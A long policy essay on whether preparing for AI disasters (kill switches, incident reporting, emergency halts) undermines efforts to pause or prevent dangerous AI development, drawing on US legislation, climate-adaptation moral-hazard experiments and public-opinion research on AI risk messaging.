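| Sanders's bill | Unveiled | No order needed | None, since the ban is permanent | Superintelligence |

No proposal to halt AI development has yet become law. A government can still act without such a law, as the White House did in June when it put two Anthropic models under export controls. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the December bills, would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Such informal power can stop a release quickly, but it depends on what the president wants, and Trump doesn't want to slow development.

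### Whether preparedness passes more easily

Gruetzemacher calls resilience measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike proposals to pause AI. The closest thing to a test of this claim is in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on published frameworks and incident reports. That bill had earlier cleared one committee by ten votes to none.

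The US government followed a similar course in 2026. A draft executive order from May would have given it 90 days to review the most powerful models before release. Trump was due to sign the draft later that month but held back after industry objections, PPC Land (2026) reports. The order he signed in June had a 30-day review, which The Next Web describes as voluntary. It kept the draft's clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, a preparedness measure, unchanged. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order, according to Fortune (2026).

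Both cases support the claim that preparedness is easier to pass, though the two sides of each comparison also differ in many other ways. SB 1047 complicates the claim because Newsom vetoed its shutdown switch, an emergency preparedness measure, along with the duties that applied before training. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction, despite a sponsor from each party. Governments passed measures that gave them information and resisted those that let them overrule a developer, and some preparedness measures are in each group. Critics can add that a law may be easy to pass because it lets developers carry on as before.

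Calls to slow development have had less success in law, but they have had some effect. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) summarises it as a call to slow capability development deliberately until safety research catches up. As that paper's title suggests, rivals who agree to slow down together may break competition law. By early December the visible results were a six-week delay at Amodei's company, a statement from OpenAI's leaders in favour of flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people, and the SAFE AI Act's clause on the pace of development.

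Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they cannot easily override a presidential veto. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and that Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

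Wiblin doubts that a strong AI bill could get that many votes. He thinks both parties may have enough support for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring kill switches. If he is right, emergency measures will pass first again, but this time they will include a way to stop AI systems. Most Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, so the obstacle in his account is the president's veto, not public resignation.

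### Stepping stone or substitute

California's record is the best evidence that preparedness can lead to powers to stop AI development. SB 53 set up an incident reporting system under the state's emergency services office. The November proposals would cut the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and have the same office investigate and update the state's safety guidance after every shutdown order. Officials who already receive reports can more easily justify asking for the power to act on them. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed stationing auditors in AI companies as an emergency preparedness measure, and the idea has since reappeared in Amodei's proposals and the SAFE AI Act. Neither case proves that the earlier measure caused the later one.

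The same record can support the opposite conclusion. Newsom refused shutdown requirements in 2024 and accepted reporting in 2025, so the state had reports but no emergency powers when the incidents of 2026 began. He returned to the kill switch because of those incidents, and SB 53 may have contributed little to that decision. Before then, in August, the Governor of California (2026) announced an initiative to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure detect, prevent and respond to cyber attacks. The initiative was sensible, but it gave work to the possible victims of AI attacks and not to the companies that build the systems.

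*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) favours resilience but recognises this objection. It notes that technology companies have used the word in arguments against regulation. According to the objection, this "reinforces narratives about technological inevitability" and leaves everyone downstream to adjust. The paper's answer is to measure what companies themselves do for resilience, such as whether they give customers tools to detect and stop failures. Most of the laws and proposals in the table also place their duties on developers, so the objection applies better to the August initiative than to them.

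The White House accord is more likely to have served as a substitute for legislation. It came with an executive order six days after the Sanders bill, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the administration hoped to prevent legislation, it did not succeed, because members of Congress were proposing stronger bills within ten weeks. But those bills came after an election that Democrats won, and nobody can tell how many Republicans would have supported them without an accord to point to.

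The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halts almost at once, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, the preventive rules would mostly begin in July 2028, and until then the emergency power would be the main federal means of stopping a dangerous model. Officials could use that time to build the teams and tests that the later rules need, but companies could also use it to persuade Congress that the emergency power made those rules unnecessary.

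## Whether talk of climate adaptation weakened support for cutting emissions

AI preparedness is too new for anyone to have measured its long-term effect on support for prevention. People working on climate policy had the same dispute much earlier, over whether talk of sea walls and drought-proof farming would weaken the effort to cut emissions. Researchers have since tested this on several thousand survey respondents and several hundred thousand Facebook users.

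### The taboo on adaptation

Environmentalists avoided discussing climate adaptation for years. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in *Earth in the Balance* (1992) that believing people can adapt to almost anything was a kind of laziness. The sociologist Anthony Giddens recalled in *The Politics of Climate Change* (2009) that "discussing adaptation was taboo among environmentalists", who expected it to hurt the campaign against climate change. Brügger, Morton and Dessai wrote in *Hand in Hand* (2015) that people saw a focus on adaptation as "defeatist".

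The taboo on discussing adaptation came from two fears. People who heard about flood defences might decide that cutting emissions was unnecessary, or that it was too late. The same person is unlikely to have both reactions, because the first comes from confidence in the defences and the second from despair about the climate. But either would reduce support for cuts, and people have raised both fears again in the dispute over AI.

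By 2007 the taboo was weakening. That year Roger Pielke and three colleagues argued in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature*, that emissions cuts would take decades to affect the climate. Meanwhile, people were becoming more exposed to bad weather for other reasons, such as the growth of towns on low-lying coasts. Scientists also expected past emissions to cause further warming even if governments made drastic cuts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set goals for both mitigation and adaptation.

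Environmentalists accepted adaptation after conceding that some harm was inevitable. They could still try to prevent further harm because warming varies in severity, and someone who thinks the world can't avoid 1.5 degrees still has good reason to avoid three. The comparison fits recoverable AI incidents fairly well, since one serious cyber attack doesn't make the next inevitable, but it fits extinction badly because nobody can concede a small part of extinction and prevent the rest.

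Global emissions rose while talk of adaptation was taboo and kept rising after the taboo lifted, so the historical record can't show whether such talk weakened support for cutting emissions. Researchers had to run experiments to test this.

### Floods, droughts and fuel taxes

Moral hazard predicts that news of protective measures will lower support for cutting emissions, while risk salience predicts that such news will raise it. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, found the second effect. They asked one group questions about adapting their own area to rising seas and left those questions out for another group. The first group was more willing to reduce their own emissions, for example by flying less, regardless of how strongly they believed in climate change. Evans and colleagues were less sure that the questions had raised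 support for mitigation in general. They thought the questions worked by making a remote danger feel closer.

Surveys by Brügger and colleagues suggest why the result might be weaker for policy. The researchers questioned more than 900 people in Britain and Switzerland in 2010, and concluded that stressing local risks might encourage people to act in their own lives, but that stressing distant risks was the better way to win support for public policy. Preventing an AI catastrophe depends much more on laws and treaties than on household choices, so stressing local risks may help less there. People who were willing to cut emissions were also usually willing to prepare for climate change. Most people evidently don't see the two as competing, though a survey taken once can't show whether hearing about one changes their view of the other.

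Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments for *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation*. In the first, people read a news article that described an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more supportive of subsidising the technology. The result did not replicate in the second experiment, which was about air conditioning in public buildings. Support for an irrigation subsidy is also an odd measure of support for mitigation, because people who back the subsidy out of fear of drought are supporting adaptation. Carrico and colleagues did not find that discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation, but their evidence that it increases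 support comes from one political group in one of the two experiments.

A fuel tax is a clearer test because it is plainly a mitigation policy and an unpopular one. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans a made-up newspaper article about a proposed gasoline tax. The control version warned that failing to limit climate change could be catastrophic. Other versions described the cost of adapting. One said that extreme weather would strain the power grid and raise bills, another put the extra cost of electricity at $500 a year, and a third added higher food prices. Support for the tax was slightly higher among people who read about the costs, and the increase was larger when the costs were specific.

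In their experiment, Greenhill and colleagues presented adaptation as a cost people would have to pay if prevention failed. A government announcing a new stockpile or response team, by contrast, usually presents it as good news. *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*, their article about the experiment in The Conversation, mentions that Miami was spending an estimated $400–500 million on measures against rising seas, such as raising flooded streets. A resident could take that news as a sign of how bad things had become or as a sign that the city had the problem under control. The experiment tested something like the first reading, so it is weak evidence about the effects of reassuring announcements.

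In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) studied farmers, who will have to do much of the work of mitigation and adaptation themselves. In early 2023 they surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers about cover crops, which are planted alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops help to limit climate change, another watched a video about how they protect a farmer's own land from its effects, and a third watched no video. The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions on a scale from 1 to 7. That autumn the researchers checked official records to see who had applied for a cover-crop subsidy.

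| | No video | Mitigation video | Adaptation video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support before the video | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Average support afterwards | 4.47 | 4.80 | 4.92 |
| Share in favour afterwards | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Share who applied for the subsidy | 15.4% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Support was significantly higher among farmers who saw the adaptation video than among those who saw no video, meaning that so large a gap was unlikely to arise by chance alone. Byfuglien and colleagues think the video raised support by drawing farmers' attention to the risks of climate change, because it also made them more worried about local effects. They report that the increase came mainly from farmers who already favoured the agreement.

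The numbers in the table support a more cautious reading. The adaptation group was already the most favourable to mitigation before it watched anything. It was about 0.3 points ahead of the no-video group beforehand and 0.45 points ahead afterwards, so the video may explain only a small part of the gap. (The earlier difference was not statistically significant, and not every farmer answered both questions.) The effects of the two videos also did not differ significantly. The experiment is good evidence that a short film about adaptation did not reduce these farmers' support for mitigation, but poor evidence that it increased that support. Neither film changed the farmers' behaviour. About half said they intended to apply for the subsidy, and about 16 per cent applied.

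Byfuglien and colleagues also summarise five experiments by Urban and colleagues (2021) with residents of four countries. In two of them, people who thought about adaptation had more favourable attitudes to mitigation afterwards.

### Worried and unworried audiences

In the summer of 2014, researchers in Britain gave 800 adults the same short account of the effects of climate change, followed by one of four texts. Each text described either mitigation or adaptation, as a job either for individuals or for the government. The researchers then measured six things, including belief in climate change, support for mitigation policies and a direct test of moral hazard, which asked whether people would care less about cutting emissions if the government took steps to adapt. On average, the choice between mitigation and adaptation made no difference to any of the six, though an average can hide opposite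 reactions.

Which text people read made some difference once the researchers took account of how worried they had been beforehand. Among the less concerned, those who read about adaptation believed more firmly in climate change, and were more willing to act and to support mitigation policies, than those who read about mitigation. Among the most concerned, the mitigation text tended to work better. The text that combined mitigation with government action put off the unconcerned most. The researchers suggested that such people tend to be on the political right and to dislike regulation. All of these effects were small compared with the effect of prior concern. Because everybody read about either mitigation or adaptation, the experiment can't show whether the adaptation text drew the unconcerned in or the mitigation text pushed them away.

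If AI audiences behave the same way, a minister speaking to the whole public and a campaign group writing to its own members should choose different messages. Talk of emergency plans might interest people who had never thought about dangerous AI, but disappoint some who already wanted a halt. The researchers thought the climate movement could accept that tradeoff because worried people would hear plenty about mitigation elsewhere. That was a reasonable assumption in Britain in 2014, when the news media discussed mitigation more than adaptation, but prevention has not had the same early lead over preparedness in public discussion of AI.

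*Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2026) reports two experiments with American adults. Republicans supported adaptation more than mitigation, especially when the researchers described it as a response to extreme weather and left out climate change, though this did not carry over to what they themselves intended to do. Democrats preferred mitigation, and the description made no difference. Bayes and colleagues conclude that talking about extreme weather could help build a coalition that includes Republicans, but could also draw attention away from longer-term consequences.

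These results support the defenders' claim that preparedness is easier to pass, at least with voters who dislike regulation. They also partly support the critics, because somebody who backs flood defences as protection against bad weather has been given no reason to cut emissions. In the same way, a government can win support for better cyber defence without mentioning that AI companies are making attacks more dangerous, but that would gain very little support for limits on those companies.

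### When the protection looks like a substitute

Solar geoengineering is a harder test. It is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles high into the atmosphere. Unlike a sea wall, which protects one town, it might lower temperatures everywhere, fairly quickly and cheaply, without anybody cutting emissions. It would not stop other effects of carbon dioxide, such as the growing acidity of the oceans, and its side effects are uncertain. In the earlier model of probability and loss, it looks like preparedness that reduces nearly all of the loss, which is when a sensible government might drop prevention.

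Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found moral hazard in an American sample, where reading about geoengineering could reduce support for mitigation among both conservatives and non-conservatives. Support fell after people read a highly optimistic description suggesting that they would not have to do much more about climate change, but a more moderate description in the same experiment had no such effect. If this carries over to AI, the greatest risk to prevention comes from people who promote resilience as a reason not to restrict developers, and presenting a plan as a second line of defence carries much less risk.

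Merk and Wagner (2022) used a far larger sample in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*. In three experiments, they showed advertisements for a large American environmental charity to about 340,000 Facebook users and counted how many liked the charity's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first experiment, an advertisement that asked whether geoengineering could help to address climate change drew about as many likes as one that asked the same about clean technology. Only the most aggressive advertisement, which called geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse", produced a clear difference, and only among users interested in the environment. Conservatives liked it more, and liberals less, than a version that attacked the oil industry without mentioning geoengineering.

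The second experiment measured newsletter sign-ups and added advertisements about carbon dioxide removal, which takes the gas out of the air and stores it. Some advertisements presented a technology as an alternative to cutting emissions. Others told readers not to be distracted by it and to support the charity's work on emissions. The table gives the percentage of users who signed up after seeing each advertisement.

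| Subject of the advertisement | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions only | 2.06 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| Carbon removal, as a distraction from cuts | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Carbon removal, as an alternative to cuts | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Solar geoengineering, as a distraction from cuts | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Solar geoengineering, as an alternative to cuts | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

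Merk and Wagner conclude that there is little to no support for moral hazard or its opposite, but this experiment fits that conclusion less well than the other two do. The emissions advertisement and the "distraction" advertisements asked readers to join the same campaign, but only 9 in every 1,000 liberals signed up after seeing a warning about solar geoengineering, compared with 21 in every 1,000 who saw the emissions advertisement. Conservatives showed no reliable difference. When the researchers repeated the test and measured likes instead of newsletter sign-ups, the results were mixed, and moderates responded better to the solar warning than to the emissions advertisement.

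Sign-ups are a poor measure of what people think about climate policy. The warnings opened by explaining an unfamiliar technology, so they may have been worse advertisements, and someone who scrolled past may support emissions cuts as strongly as before. But the result suggests that, even without moral hazard, a campaign may recruit fewer people for the main cause if it uses its one chance to reach a reader to talk about the backup.

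Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, found weak evidence of the same drawback in the most careful experiment of the group. Earlier studies had conflicted. For example, reading about solar geoengineering made Germans more willing to invest in mitigation but had no effect on Britons' willingness to pay taxes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo thought poor design explained some of the disagreement, since participants who guess a study's purpose may change their answers. To hide theirs, they told 2,284 Americans that the survey covered current topics, and mixed in texts on abortion and gene editing. Each person also read a text about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways to cut emissions or racism, depending on their group. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could give the money to a climate charity, one of two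 other charities or nobody.

The geoengineering text changed very little. About 15.4 per cent of the people who read it gave to the climate charity, against 14.8 per cent of those who read about racism. Clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut emissions were also similar. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo then tested how large an effect they could rule out, and put the limit for donations at five percentage points in either direction. Because only about 15 per cent of each group gave to the climate charity, a loss of nearly a third of its donors would still fall within that limit. Their best estimate is close to zero, but a fairly large effect on donations remains possible.

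Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's results also depend on the comparison group. On a five-point scale, readers of the geoengineering text rated their intention to cut emissions at 3.25, about the same as the 3.29 of people who had read about racism. Those who read about ordinary ways to cut emissions rated it at 3.45. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the gap between the two climate texts was statistically significant. They reasonably say that this is not moral hazard, because the geoengineering text did not lower intentions below what they would otherwise have been. But the choice between the two climate texts still matters if a newspaper has room for only one climate article.

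One experiment also came close to measuring fatalism. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,509 Americans read about solar geoengineering, the need to cut emissions, both or neither. Average support for climate policy did not change significantly in any group. People who read about geoengineering were more inclined to think that, without cuts, the world might end up using unproven and harmful technologies, and they were less confident that technology could solve the problem by itself. Apparently, an alarming backup plan can give people a reason to favor prevention. The public might react similarly to Gruetzemacher's last resort against a hostile AI, which is to shut down power supplies and factories.

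The researchers also asked whether humanity could limit future warming by cutting emissions now. People who had read both texts were slightly more likely to agree than people who had read neither. For people who had read only about geoengineering, the estimated effect was slightly negative, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Both effects were small, but they suggest an easy precaution. A government that publishes an emergency plan can also state in it that prevention is possible and describe its prevention efforts.

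### When adaptation does assert collapse

None of these experiments involved telling people that catastrophe was certain. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, came close to saying so in *Deep Adaptation*, a paper he published himself in 2018 after declining to make major changes that an academic journal's reviewers had asked for. He invited readers to reconsider their work and lives in the face of an "inevitable near-term social collapse" caused by climate change. By collapse he meant the end of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter and security, at different times in different places. He recommended resilience, by which he meant asking what people most want to keep. He also recommended giving some things up, such as homes on vulnerable coasts, and restoring older ways of living that depend less on fossil fuels.

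Bendell's paper meets the strict definition of an inevitability claim. Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt argued in openDemocracy in 2020 that neither climate science nor social science supports its prediction, that Bendell had relied on weak or misread evidence about sudden climate change, and that such doomism discourages people from cutting emissions. In a revised edition that year, Bendell presented the inevitability of collapse as his own belief. That is more candid, but a reader who trusts him will still conclude that it is too late.

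Bendell denied that his message made people passive. He reported that mature students he had asked to consider collapse inevitable had not become apathetic, and that some had become more creative and less concerned with convention. This is weak evidence, because he was judging his own students, who had chosen to study the subject with him. But he also contributed a chapter to the handbook of Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that demanded that Britain cut its net emissions to zero by 2025. So at least some people who expected collapse, or took the prospect seriously, were campaigning for much faster emissions cuts than any government offered. They may have been unusual, and there is no way to count readers who gave up without saying so.

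Narayan's forecast of a major cyber attack resembles the ordinary concession that some warming will happen. An official strategy would resemble *Deep Adaptation* only if it presented the collapse of society or an AI takeover as impossible to prevent, and the plans and laws that governments have published so far don't do that. The reassuring results of the climate experiments apply only to documents that concede some harm without calling catastrophe inevitable.

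### Brief messages and absent officials

Each of these experiments exposed people to a single short message, and most measured the effect within minutes. Public debate repeats its messages, and hearing for ten years that the country must be ready for AI disasters might change a person's beliefs, in either direction, in ways that a 90-second film could not. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also acknowledge that hiding the purpose of their experiment may have made the text too subtle to have an effect.

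Most of the results concern what people said. Where researchers measured behaviour, they chose small acts, such as a donation of a few pence, a like or a newsletter sign-up, and even these seldom changed. The only demanding measure was the Norwegian subsidy, which the videos did not affect. The behavioural evidence therefore gives little support to either moral hazard or risk salience.

None of these experiments measured what officials do with budgets or laws, where critics of AI preparedness expect much of the damage. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say that their findings may not apply to decision-makers. They mention a laboratory game about a climate disaster, run by Andrews and colleagues (2022). Players in the role of citizens showed no moral hazard, but players in the role of policymakers somewhat expected it of them. Andrews and colleagues concluded that this expectation undermined mitigation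 in the game. If real officials reason in the same way, their mistaken expectation of moral hazard among the public could do harm.

Merk and Wagner suspect that policymakers' perceptions and organised interests matter more than the average voter's reaction. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". An oil company that wants to avoid a carbon tax needs to sway only a few ministers who are looking for a reason to delay, and geoengineering can be that reason even if most voters don't believe in it. Ihori and McGuire's dike office, which stops building because another office runs the stockpile, would make that mistake even if public opinion didn't change.

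## How the public hears messages about AI risk, regulation and halting development

Polls show that most Americans want AI to slow down and that most also expect companies to build very powerful systems anyway. A few researchers have tested AI messages, mainly about jobs, and found that they changed opinions a little and behaviour hardly at all. No published experiment appears to have compared a message about preparing for an AI catastrophe with one about preventing it.

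### What people want and what they expect

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible, yet about half expected it to happen "quickly with minimal safeguards".

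Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results, which show that gap in more detail. Respondents read descriptions of expert-level AI, which works on its own and matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which is in effect another name for superintelligence.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expect somebody to develop it | 75% | 67% |
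| Expect something to prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure | 10% | 11% |
| Want no development until it is proven safe, or ever | 57% | 64% |

Some of the people who expected something to prevent superhuman AI thought the technology would fall short, so fewer than a quarter expected governments to stop it. The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a pause in 2023 and is not neutral, but respondents read about benefits as well as risks. Other polls point the same way. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). That September, 64 per cent thought so in a poll of 2,140 adults, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A month later, Mousicos's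 *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Expecting companies to build superhuman AI is different from believing that nobody could stop them. A respondent might think the current government won't act but the next one could. Bryson Gillette calls its result "perceived inevitability", but the survey asked what would happen, not what people could change.

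The survey's breakdown by knowledge gives some reason to doubt that expecting powerful AI makes people stop resisting it. Among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 86 per cent expected expert-level AI to arrive, and 71 per cent opposed developing it under current conditions. Among low scorers, the figures were 59 and 45 per cent. By contrast, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than average to expect something to prevent expert-level AI, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development. If expecting AI led to resignation, the groups most likely to expect it should have opposed it least. But these are comparisons between groups, and knowing more could raise both expectation and opposition.

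Public concern has also grown. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 48.9 per cent of Americans said AI development was too fast, about 15 points fewer than in the 2026 polls. The questions were worded differently, and nobody can separate the effect of preparedness talk from that of three years of AI news. But the rise suggests that the public is not giving up.

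### Signs of resignation

Some people think it is too late to stop AI. The subtitle of Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* attributes this belief to readers, based on their comments. But in the poll the article reports, 46 per cent of 1,787 readers wanted to stop AI development immediately and 30 per cent wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed. Nine per cent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5 per cent thought AI would never surpass human intelligence. The article does not account for the remaining tenth. The 30 per cent who wanted a delay would have had no reason to ask for one if they thought it was too late.

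The poll in *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* is weak evidence about the wider public because readers chose whether to answer it. They had also just read an alarming introduction, in which Afifi-Sabet asked whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". Three-quarters of those who voted wanted to stop or delay AI, so the alarm evidently didn't leave most of them passive.

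Personal powerlessness may be more common than a belief that nobody can act. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks to threaten his job, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He is right that one truck driver can't control AI, but he could still want Congress to act. Researchers at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI policy, found the same attitude when they surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that respondents saw technological change as something that "happens to them".

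Researchers found that the Swedish public, far from being fatalistic, tended to think transformative developments in AI unlikely. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) warns that this could lead to too little spending on long-term safety. To such an audience, a visible emergency plan might be the first sign that officials take the danger seriously.

Fatalism may matter more among officials. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses a US Senate committee's hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often presented AI development as unavoidable, and one said the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, argued that pausing development was unfeasible. The study's explanation is that he had absorbed the industry's assumption, but he may have reached that view by himself,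 for example by counting votes. Either way, he was resigned to AI's advance, not to catastrophe, and the people encouraging that view were selling AI rather than planning for emergencies.

### Telling people that AI is coming soon

A message that gives a date for the arrival of powerful AI assumes it will arrive, much as "when, not if" does. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested such messages on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Separate groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Participants then rated their worry about losing jobs and their support for retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

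The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading a forecast raised concern about unemployment when the researchers combined the three groups. The forecasts did not change support for any policy, and earlier dates had no more effect than later ones. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable.

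The experiment is equally weak evidence against the critics and the defenders. Presenting AI as imminent made people more worried but didn't change their support for limits on automation. That support should have fallen if the message had made people give up, and the extra worry didn't raise it. With only about 600 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest effects, and people may feel very differently about losing a job than about losing control of AI.

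For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy. The optimistic politician promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one to protect workers from it, and the balanced one to do both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition matching one of the three positions.

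| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The balanced statement most resembles what governments say about preparedness, because it accepts the technology and promises protection against its effects. People who read it were more likely to want politicians to act and less likely to act themselves. But nearly all the lost signatures would have gone to the petition in favour of AI, so the result supports the critics less than it first appears to. The optimistic statement was the one that reduced support for the workers' petition, by about 2.3 points. As with the rosiest description of solar geoengineering, the message that played down the problem weakened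 support for protection.

None of these effects was large, and they faded. Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a petition on Change.org. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared. In the meantime, the United States had held an election and the German government had fallen, and these events may have displaced the effect of one short text.

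### When a real incident replaces a warning

In the summer of 2026 the American research firm Engagious looked for arguments that would win support for AI safety rules. It ran dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. One message in July told them to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

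By the second round, in August, more details of the breach at Hugging Face had emerged, and the researchers used that story in place of the executives' warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sizable effect, with dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seeming plausible. However, the summary includes no sample sizes or percentages, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script. For instance, they acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

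Participants in both rounds also heard about six proposed measures: government testing of AI systems for risks, company reports of worrying incidents, a mandatory "kill switch" at every company for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips, a right for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more local control over data centres. In the first round, people supported all six whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The groups evidently accepted emergency preparedness measures, such as incident reporting and the kill switch, along with measures that can serve prevention, such as testing and export controls.

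These results favour the defenders. Participants who didn't believe in catastrophe still backed a kill switch, so a politician could propose one without first persuading people that AI might kill them. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation once the danger seemed plausible to them. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, which suits proposals such as reporting rules. But Engagious didn't ask the groups to choose between preparing for disasters and halting development, and a focus group of people who agree with one another can exaggerate support.

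### Whether extinction warnings breed fatalism

Defenders of preparedness can make the same charge against their critics. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by two leaders of MIRI, may leave people feeling at least as helpless as an emergency plan would. The title makes catastrophe conditional on someone building superhuman AI, but a listener who already expects companies to build it, as two-thirds of Americans did in 2025, can conclude that everyone will die.

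Trippenbach and colleagues tested extinction warnings against messages on five other themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each theme and showed each person 15 sets of four. From each set, people picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and came last or second to last with most groups of people. They ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth out of six.

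This method produces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if every message works. The test had no control group, so the results can't show whether an extinction warning makes people less active than hearing nothing. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone felt hopeless. The test is good evidence that a campaign that can run only one advertisement should talk about jobs or children, but it provides no evidence about fatalism.

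Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of their own death. Psychologists find that such reminders often make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believed. Someone who reacts this way to an extinction warning would probably change the subject rather than despair. The researchers also note that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. This fits what Engagious saw when a real break-in replaced the executives' predictions. It would also explain why emergency plans for cyber attacks, which many people have experienced, might hold attention better than plans for an AI takeover.

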